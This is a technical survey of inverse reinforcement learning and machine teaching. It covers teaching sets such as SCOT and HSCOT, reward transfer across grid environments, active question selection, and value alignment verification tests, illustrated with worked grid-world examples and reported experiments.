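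A learner can limit the damage by checking for signs of teaching first. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), the learner watches a tutor pick colored balls, most of which are purple. It infers that purple is irrelevant to the goal only after the tutor has picked purple less often than expected five times in a row. A reward learner could likewise start with λ near zero and raise it as evidence of teaching builds up, but Brown and Niekum leave for future work the problem of estimating how informative a demonstrator is.

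## Does a reward taught in one environment hold in another?

A teaching set can work perfectly in one environment and still leave the learner with a reward that fails in another. In the running example's grid, the learner may settle on any grey penalty at least 2.539 times the white one, but a grid with a longer detour has a different threshold.

### Taller grids with the same two colors

Suppose the grid gets more rows, with the terminal cell still in the top left corner and the middle column grey except for its bottom cell. The shortcut from the top right through grey still takes two moves, but each extra row makes the white detour two moves longer. The true weights are (−1, −4) and γ = 0.9 in every grid.

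| Rows | Moves in the white detour | Teacher's route from the top right | Grey penalties that fit, if the white penalty is 1 | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | detour | at least 2.539 | 6% |
| 3 | 6 | detour | at least 3.786 | 4.1% |
| 4 | 8 | shortcut | from 3.786 to 4.795 | 0.8% |

A learner taught in the two-row grid may learn the weights (−1, −3). In the three-row grid, it then takes the shortcut from the top right, which scores −5.41 under the true reward, while the detour scores −5.22. It could equally well learn (−1, −40) in the two-row grid, and would then make the opposite mistake in the four-row grid, taking the detour, which scores −6.13, instead of the shortcut, which scores −5.41. More demonstrations in the two-row grid can't prevent either mistake, because with either set of weights the learner already behaves exactly like the teacher there.

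Each taller grid's class lies inside the classes of the shorter ones, so a reward taught in the four-row grid works in all three. Teaching it takes two runs. The teacher takes the shortcut from the top right, which shows that the grey penalty is at most 4.795. The teacher starting from the cell below goes down and around instead of moving up to use the same shortcut, which shows that the penalty is at least 3.786.

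Larian and colleagues found that the layout of a grid often makes a large difference to how far demonstrations narrow down the reward. They sampled 200 grids with two rows and three columns, placing the terminal cell at random and coloring between one and five cells grey. Even with every optimal demonstration, some layouts left a thin wedge of possible rewards, while others, especially those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

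### What one environment can never reveal

All three grids show that grey is worse than white, and differ only in how precisely they determine the penalty. An environment can also reveal nothing about part of the reward, and Larian and colleagues prove a theorem about this case. Take the difference in discounted feature sums between each pair of possible runs in environment 1, and let V₁ be the span of these differences, meaning every vector you can get by scaling and adding them. If environment 2 has a difference that lies outside V₁, then some reward fits all possible error-free feedback from environment 1 but not all such feedback from environment 2. Feedback here includes comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as well as demonstrations.

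The proof adds something to the true weights that environment 1 cannot detect. Let z be a difference from environment 2 that lies outside V₁, and let u be the part of z that is perpendicular to V₁. For any number c and any difference v in V₁,

(w* + cu) · v = w* · v.

Any two runs in environment 1 therefore have the same gap in value under w* and w* + cu, so no feedback there can distinguish the two rewards. In environment 2, replacing w* with w* + cu changes the gap between the two runs that produced z by c(u · z), which is not zero. If c is large enough and has the right sign, the better of the two runs becomes the worse one.

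For example, suppose we add a third feature for red cells, so that the true weights are (−1, −4, −8), and teach in the two-row grid, which has no red cells. Every difference has a zero in third place, so u is (0, 0, 1) and the learner's red weight could be anything. If it were +5, the learner would behave perfectly in this grid but head for red cells in a grid that has them.

Reversing the ranking of two runs doesn't always change behavior, since the agent might never choose either one. But if two runs from the same start differ along u, at least one of them also differs from the optimal run along u, and a large enough c of the right sign makes that run better than the optimal one.

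The learner fails in the taller white-and-grey grids because demonstrations give inequalities, and a range of grey penalties is consistent with them. The theorem doesn't explain these failures, since runs in the two-row grid can differ by an extra white cell or by a grey one, and their differences already span the whole plane. Other feedback could narrow the range of grey penalties without a new environment. The two comparisons described earlier, which put the grey penalty between 3.79 and 4.32 times the white one in the two-row grid, would be enough for all three grids.

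### Covering the constraints with environments first

To teach one reward for many environments, Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). The teacher knows the true reward and how every training environment works. It lists every constraint that any available piece of feedback could produce in any of these environments and removes duplicates. It then solves two cover problems greedily:

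1. Add the environment that can produce the most uncovered constraints, until the chosen environments can produce all of them.
2. Within those environments, add the piece of feedback that covers the most uncovered constraints, until none is left.

This order suits a teacher who wants to minimize the number of environments first and the amount of feedback second. Suppose one environment can produce six constraints but needs a separate demonstration for each, while two others can each produce a different three of the six with a single demonstration. HSCOT picks the first environment and gives six demonstrations, although one in each of the other two would be enough. This saves work only if setting up an extra environment takes more work than giving four demonstrations.

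HSCOT also keeps redundant constraints, which SCOT removes. Keeping them made the teaching sets roughly four times as large in Brown and Niekum's random grids. When there are several environments, keeping them can also require the teacher to use extra ones.

In the white-and-grey example, two runs in the four-row grid are enough for all three grids. But the constraint 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ comes only from the two-row grid. The four-row grid's constraints imply it, but none of them points in exactly the same direction, so HSCOT treats it as uncovered. The three-row grid also has a constraint that neither of the others has, 2.385w₀ ≥ w₁, from the right-hand cell of its middle row. HSCOT would therefore use all three grids and need four runs to cover every distinct constraint. Removing redundant constraints from the combined list first would reduce this to two runs in one grid.

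### The test on grids and lava worlds

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 random 6×6 grids and 50 small worlds with lava. Within each set, the environments shared a reward but had different layouts. The reward in the lava worlds had four features, with weights of −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing on lava, −2 for being next to lava and −0.05 for each step.

The researchers held out 20% of the environments, which left 40 of each kind for teaching. They compared HSCOT with a uniform teacher, which gave the same amount of feedback but drew it at random from the training environments. A maximum-margin learner then inferred the reward. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds.

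The rewards that HSCOT taught lost no value in the held-out grids with any of the four kinds of feedback, and almost none in the held-out lava worlds. The uniform teacher's rewards lost value in both. With demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 grids and 5.5 lava worlds, while the uniform teacher used 5.2 and 7.1. The uniform teacher did worse despite using more environments, so the choice of environments and demonstrations must have mattered more than the number of environments.

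The teaching sets were probably very small, and HSCOT was allowed the same number of demonstrations as the uniform teacher. If the uniform teacher was equally likely to draw from each of the 40 environments, it would need five or six demonstrations to reach an average of 5.2 different environments, and seven or eight to reach 7.1.

Larian and colleagues also report that HSCOT covered every constraint, while the uniform teacher covered only a small fraction. This is weaker evidence, because HSCOT is designed to continue until it has covered them all. Full coverage also doesn't guarantee a good reward if the feedback is weak. In a set of lava worlds in their appendix, HSCOT left an average loss of 0.188 when it used only emergency stops, and no loss with each of the other kinds of feedback.

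The algorithm does not guarantee success in a new environment, but success is likely if the new environment is drawn at random from the same distribution as the 40 training environments. Together, the constraints from all 41 environments leave a class of rewards with some number m of facets. Removing an environment enlarges this class only if that environment is the sole source of some facet, which can be true of at most m of the 41. Each of the 41 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new environment rules out a reward that the training environments allowed is at most m/41.

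With two features and no ties, m is at most 2, so the chance is at most 5%. With more features, m can be much larger. The argument also doesn't apply to environments of a different kind, such as a grid much taller than any the teacher used.

### When the demonstrator is noisy

A learner that knows β can infer the sizes of value gaps from a noisy demonstrator's mistakes. With unlimited demonstrations, it could therefore find the weights (−1, −4) exactly from the two-row grid alone. It would fail to detect only changes to the reward that affect no choice, such as a change to the red weight in a grid without red cells.

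More of the reward stays undetermined if every action in every state can have its own reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which two environments are enough to find such a reward. A single environment leaves one number per state undetermined, the potential in potential shaping. But shaping that leaves behavior unchanged in one environment usually changes it in another, because the same actions lead to different states.

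Rolland and colleagues combine the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into a matrix with 2|S| columns. They prove that the demonstrators' policies determine the reward, up to a constant, exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Two 10×10 grids met this condition even though they differed only in how often a move went to a random neighboring cell, 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

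A learner can't identify some rewards, however many environments it uses. If part of the state, such as the wind, changes regardless of what the agent does, then some of the reward attached to it can't affect any choice. The learner may not need to know that part of the reward. In a windy grid with 400 states, the learner couldn't determine the reward from four demonstrators who faced different wind patterns, but it could still act optimally under new ones.

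Assuming that the reward depends only on known features can remove the ambiguity. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix for two environments had rank 552, below the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues limited the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments determined the weights exactly.

A rank test gives only a yes or no, but *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that how much two environments differ also matters. It measures the angle between the sets of reward changes that demonstrations in each environment cannot reveal, excluding constant shifts, which are hidden in both. The larger this angle, the better the learned reward transfers. Two grids in which 20% and 21% of moves go in an unintended direction might pass the rank test, but the angle would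 be small, so demonstrations in the second would add little to those in the first.

### Choosing environments without knowing the reward

The idea of choosing environments to find a reward goes back to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). In that paper, the learner can design environments and see an agent's optimal policy in each. If it can set the transitions freely, it needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments to find a separate reward for each of d states to within ε.

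The learner first finds the best state by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time. It finds the worst state the same way. It then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 100 states and rewards scaled from 0 to 1, finding every reward to within 0.01 takes about 21 environments, seven for each of the three searches.

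In practice, a learner usually has to choose from environments that already exist. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner with a fixed list of environments and a noisy demonstrator whose β the learner knows. Unlike HSCOT's teacher, this learner doesn't know the reward, so it has to use its current estimate of the reward to decide where another demonstration would help most.

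They measure the information in an environment with a Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the weights. The value includes a bonus for randomness, which makes the demonstrator noisy. If there is one starting state and actions have deterministic outcomes, the Hessian equals β times the covariance matrix of the feature sums across the demonstrator's runs. A change in the weights is easy to detect if it changes the values of these runs by very different amounts, and impossible to detect if it changes them all equally.

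The directions that an environment can reveal form its identifiable subspace. If the environment has one starting state and deterministic transitions, this subspace is the same kind of span as V in Larian and colleagues' theorem.

For example, take the three paths from the top right in the earlier maximum-entropy example, which the demonstrator chose 55%, 30% and 15% of the time. With β = 1, the Hessian is

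| | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 0.85 | −0.28 |
| **Grey** | −0.28 | 0.10 |

The demonstrations provide the least information in roughly the direction (1, 3). Adding (1, 3) to the weights raises the values of the three paths by similar amounts (4.10, 4.69 and 4.51), so the demonstrator's choices hardly change. The information in this direction is only 0.007, compared with 0.94 in the best-estimated direction, so estimating it equally well would take about 130 times as many demonstrations. An error in this direction is hard to detect and does little harm in this grid, because it barely changes how the paths compare. It could do more harm in an environment where the available paths differ more in that direction.

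Villin and colleagues' learner adds up the Hessians from its demonstrations so far. For each environment on the list, it finds the direction in which a new demonstration would provide the most information relative to that total, then chooses the environment where this ratio is highest. Because the Hessians depend on the unknown weights, the learner first cycles through the whole list until its estimate of them is reliable.

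They prove that the worst loss across the list shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations, provided the warm-up is long enough and uses at most half of them. The error in the weights shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n, but near the true weights the loss is proportional to the square of that error, because small departures from an optimal policy barely change its value. The bound on the loss depends on how many dimensions of the reward the list can reveal, and the length of the list affects only the warm-up.

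If behavior in an environment outside the list depends on directions that no listed environment reveals, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations can't reduce. For example, a learner that had seen only white and grey cells would have this problem in a grid with red cells.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version of the learner without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The fivefold saving comes from the version without the warm-up, which the proof doesn't cover. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the cells it could reach had the same reward.

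Villin and colleagues also tested lists of ten environments that differed from one another to varying degrees. On lists of equivalent environments, choosing made no difference. On the more varied lists, they measured the worst loss in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations:

| Learner | Environments all about equally different | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| stays in one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
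| cycles through the list | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| chooses after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.14 |

When the environments all differed from each other by about the same amount, nearly all of the improvement came from using more than one. Choosing which ones to use helped much more when some environments were nearly interchangeable and others were unusual.

### Two sets of assumptions

HSCOT and Villin and colleagues' method both use several environments to learn one reward, but they are suited to different situations:

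| | HSCOT | Villin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the environments | a teacher who knows the reward | a learner who doesn't |
| Who chooses what to show there | the same teacher | nobody; the demonstrator's runs are random |
| Feedback | four kinds, free of errors | noisy demonstrations with a known β |
| Stopping point | every constraint covered | a fixed number of demonstrations |
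| New environments | no bound, but should resemble the training ones | a bound that includes what the list can't reveal |

HSCOT's handful of demonstrations is not comparable to the 20 to 100 in the maze test, because HSCOT's teacher already knows the reward and can pick the most informative starting points.

The methods also respond differently when their assumptions are wrong. HSCOT's hard constraints don't allow for mistakes by the teacher, whereas Villin and colleagues' method allows for some. If the learner's β is wrong, their guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the assumed behavior.

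## What does the minimum say about learners that choose their own questions?

In active learning, the learner chooses a situation, asks what the teacher would do there, and uses the answer to choose the next situation. Unlike a teacher who picks the demonstrations, the learner has to choose without knowing the reward.

To show how much this matters, the table gives roughly how many labeled points it takes to locate the threshold between 0 and 1 to within ε.

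| ε | Random points (1/ε) | Learner's own queries (log₂ 1/ε) | Teacher's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls switching from random points to queries an exponential speedup. A teacher needs even fewer examples, because the learner has to search for the threshold, while the teacher already knows it and only has to rule out the alternatives.

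### A floor for learners that must be certain

An active learner that stops only when every reward that fits the answers is acceptable can't use fewer demonstrations than the teaching dimension of the true reward. Its questions and their answers form a teaching set by definition, and a teacher who knew the reward could have given the same demonstrations without being asked.

Sometimes the learner needs no more runs than the teacher's minimum. In the running grid example, the learner can start by asking for a run from the top right. If the teacher takes the detour, that one run is enough. If the teacher takes the shortcut but otherwise avoids grey, the learner needs one more run, from the bottom row. The teacher's minimum for such a reward is also two.

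In other problems the learner needs far more. If the agent that accepts or rejects items with ten yes-or-no properties accepts exactly one of the 1,024 possible items, a teacher needs 11 demonstrations: the acceptable item and the ten that differ from it in one property. A learner has to find the acceptable item first. If every item is equally likely to be acceptable, this takes 512.5 questions on average, whatever order it asks in. On average, five of the ten neighboring items are then still left to ask about, which brings the total to about 518. But if the agent rejects everything, the teacher and the learner both need all 1,024 items.

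The minimum is a lower bound on the number of questions only if the learner asks for the same kind of demonstration that the teacher would give. A learner that asks for comparisons between runs could need fewer questions, or more. The argument also assumes that the teacher makes no errors, because a learner that expects errors is never certain of the reward. A weaker bound holds even with errors. Someone who knows the reward, but can choose only the situations and not what the demonstrator does in them, could always copy the learner's way of choosing. With the same stopping rule, the best choice of situations therefore takes no more demonstrations on average than the learner's.

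### Active learners against SCOT

Brown and Niekum used SCOT to judge how well active learners choose their questions. They generated 100 random 10×10 grids whose cells each had one of ten features, with γ = 0.95. Each question was a starting cell, and the answer was an optimal run of 20 steps from there. After each answer, a Bayesian learner with β = 100 inferred the most likely reward and planned with it, and they measured the plan's loss under the true reward.

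They compared SCOT's sequence of runs with random questions and three published rules for choosing the next question:

| Rule | Where the learner asks next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| entropy | where it is least sure which action the teacher would take | no better than random by the end |
| information gain | where it expects the answer to change its beliefs most | better than entropy on later questions |
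| value at risk | where the 95th percentile of its possible loss is highest | close to SCOT |

All the rules did about equally well on the first few questions, probably because almost any run teaches the learner something at that stage. Differences appeared later, when most runs repeated what the learner already knew.

SCOT can't serve as an active learner, because it needs the optimal policy before it can choose demonstrations. It is impressive that the value-at-risk rule came close to SCOT without that information.

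### Why SCOT's count isn't a lower bound

Brown and Niekum describe SCOT both as an approximation to the best sequence of questions and as a lower bound on the number of questions an active learner needs. The second description is wrong. SCOT's count is an upper bound on the minimum, because its greedy selection can use more demonstrations than necessary. An active learner could therefore need fewer demonstrations than SCOT uses, even if it needs at least as many as the best possible teacher.

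The most direct way to get a true lower bound is to solve the cover problem exactly with an integer program. This may well be feasible, since there are only 100 candidate runs, one per starting cell.

If it isn't, a linear program gives a bound quickly. It allows the teacher to use fractions of a demonstration:

minimize the sum of x_τ over all runs τ, subject to x_τ ≥ 0 and, for every constraint, the x_τ of the runs that cover it adding up to at least 1.

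Every teaching set is a solution in which each x_τ is 0 or 1, so the program's minimum can't exceed the size of the smallest teaching set. With the three demonstrations that cover {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, using half of each covers every constraint, for a total of 1.5. The teacher can only give whole demonstrations, so it needs at least two, and two is the true minimum. The earlier method, which looks for a set of constraints such that no demonstration covers more than one of them, gave a bound of one.

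The crudest lower bound on the minimum is the number of runs SCOT chooses divided by its worst-case ratio H(q), where q is the most constraints that any run covers. In a 20-step run with four actions, the demonstrator passes over three alternatives at each step, or 60 in total, so q is at most 60 and H(q) is at most 4.68. If SCOT chose ten runs, this bound would show only that the minimum is at least three.

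Even the exact minimum wouldn't give a lower bound on the losses in this benchmark. The minimum is the number of demonstrations a learner needs to be certain, but Brown and Niekum measured the average loss of a learner that acts on its single most likely reward. That learner may do well long before it could be certain. In the polygon tower with n = 44, a learner judged on average loss could stop after one demonstration instead of 22. SCOT also orders its runs by how many constraints they cover rather than how much loss they prevent, so another sequence could have a lower loss at every point before the last.

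### Newer ways to choose questions

Later work explains why entropy is a poor guide. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses a 6×6 grid with mud, water and lava, whose penalties the learner has to find, and a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. No action in jail changes what happens next, so a noisily rational demonstrator picks every action equally often there. Because the learner can never predict the next action, a rule that seeks out unpredictable actions asked for demonstrations from jail every time and learned nothing.

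Under their own rule, the learner requests the run with the highest expected information gain about the reward. A run is informative only if different rewards predict different behavior, so the jail cell scores zero. The rule beat random choice and the entropy rules in both environments they tested.

They also found that a whole run taught the learner more than a single action did, but less than 8.8 separately chosen actions, 8.8 being the average number of steps in a run. Which is better depends on whether the demonstrator finds it easier to finish a run or to answer several unrelated questions.

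A second paper, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), lets the learner stop once it is at least 1 − δ sure that its policy's loss is below ε. Until then, the learner asks where it expects to learn most about whether its planned actions are correct, nearly correct or wrong. An action is nearly correct if it loses less than ε(1 − γ) in one step, because losses of that size at every step add up to less than ε. Once the learner knows to avoid lava, for example, it doesn't need to find out exactly how bad lava is.

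They prove that the expected number of questions is at most

4 ln 3 × |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²).

This was the first such guarantee for active learners with noisy demonstrators, but it is extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it allows about 1.5 trillion questions. A variant of the rule gives more weight to states that the learner's policy visits often. In tests on 10×10 grids with β = 4 and two possible starting cells, this variant met the stopping condition for ε = δ = 0.1 after about 50 questions.

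The value-at-risk rule performed fairly well. It roughly matched the new rules on 8×8 grids where episodes could start anywhere, but fell behind that variant when there were only two starting cells. One weakness is that it selects starting states with a large possible loss, but the decision that causes the loss may come later. Suppose one action in a first state gives +2 and the other −2, and both lead to a second state where the actions give +10 and −10. The learner doesn't know which action gives which reward, and episodes start equally often in the two states. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss is largest from the first state, so the rule selects that state. The answer reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the second state would reduce it to 1.

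These experiments compare active learners with one another and with random choice. Villin and colleagues, for example, test a learner that chooses environments against another active method and simpler ones, such as cycling through a list of environments. These comparisons show which selection rules are better, but not how far the best one is from what a teacher could achieve.

### Testing a reward instead of teaching it

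The constraints that define a teaching set can also be used to check whether an agent has already learned an acceptable reward. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test. Unlike a teacher, an examiner presents situations without showing the right actions, then checks the agent's answers.

The test uses the half-space constraints for the human's optimal policy, with the redundant ones removed. Every inequality is strict, which excludes the zero reward and edge cases such as (0, −1) in the running grid. In that grid, a robot passes if its weights satisfy w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀, so (−1, −40) passes and (−1, −2) fails. The examiner doesn't have to plan with the robot's reward, and the same test works for every robot.

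The length of the test depends on what the examiner can ask:

| Question to the robot | Number needed | In the running grid |
|---|---|---|
| What are your reward weights? | 1 | 1 |
| What is your reward in this state? | at most d | 2 |
| How much is this state or action worth to you? | at most d(k + 1), if an action has at most k possible outcomes | at most 4 |
| Which of these two runs do you prefer? | depends on the constraints | 2 |

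The two preference questions for the grid are whether the robot prefers the detour to the shortcut, and whether it prefers finishing to waiting on a white cell. Brown and colleagues' example, an island surrounded by water, also takes two questions. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk on land than in water.

Asking the robot to act takes longer. If the examiner must be certain, the robot's correct answers have to rule out every unacceptable reward, which makes them a teaching set. A test made of demonstrations therefore can't be shorter than the teaching dimension. Brown and colleagues used SCOT's runs as a test by hiding the actions and asking the robot to fill them in. They gave this and other tests to 50 misaligned agents in random grids of various sizes. Asking for weights or preferences caught every agent, as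 the theory requires, while the SCOT test occasionally passed one that should have failed. Ties are a likely reason, since a robot rewarded only for staying on white cells may happen to move the right way.

The guarantees assume that the robot plans perfectly for a reward built from the same features as the human's. Without that assumption, no finite number of questions about actions is enough. A robot that moves at random has about a one in a million chance of answering ten four-way questions correctly. A robot that chooses the right action everywhere except in one untested state will always pass. The questions about weights and preferences also require honest answers.

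The test can also fail a safe robot. Suppose the human's weights are (−1, −2.539), so that the detour and the shortcut tie. A robot with weights (−1, −4) always takes the detour, which is optimal for the human. But the test requires the robot to rank every action that is optimal for the human above every action that isn't. This robot ranks wasting a move and then taking the detour above taking the shortcut, so it fails.

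People often can't write down their reward, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences between pairs of runs in a driving simulator. With a simulated human, one test classified every reward correctly using only six of the 100 preferences collected. With real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for about half the rewards to be aligned, so guessing would have scored around 50%.

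Their most surprising result is a test for all environments that share the same states and reward. An examiner who knows the correct reward needs only two environments, however many states there are, whereas the number that Amin and Singh's learner needs grows slowly with the number of states. In each state, the robot can stay or gamble between the best and worst states. If a state's reward is 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the examiner sets the chance of the best state slightly below 0.6 in one environment, where the robot should stay, and slightly above 0.6 in the other, where it should gamble.

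The gap on each side is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the largest discount factor the test has to cover. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the chances are 0.595 and 0.605. This is the same method as teaching a threshold with two points, applied to every state at once. However, the examiner has to see the robot's whole policy in both environments and rule out a robot that values every state equally, because such a robot could pass by breaking ties the right way.
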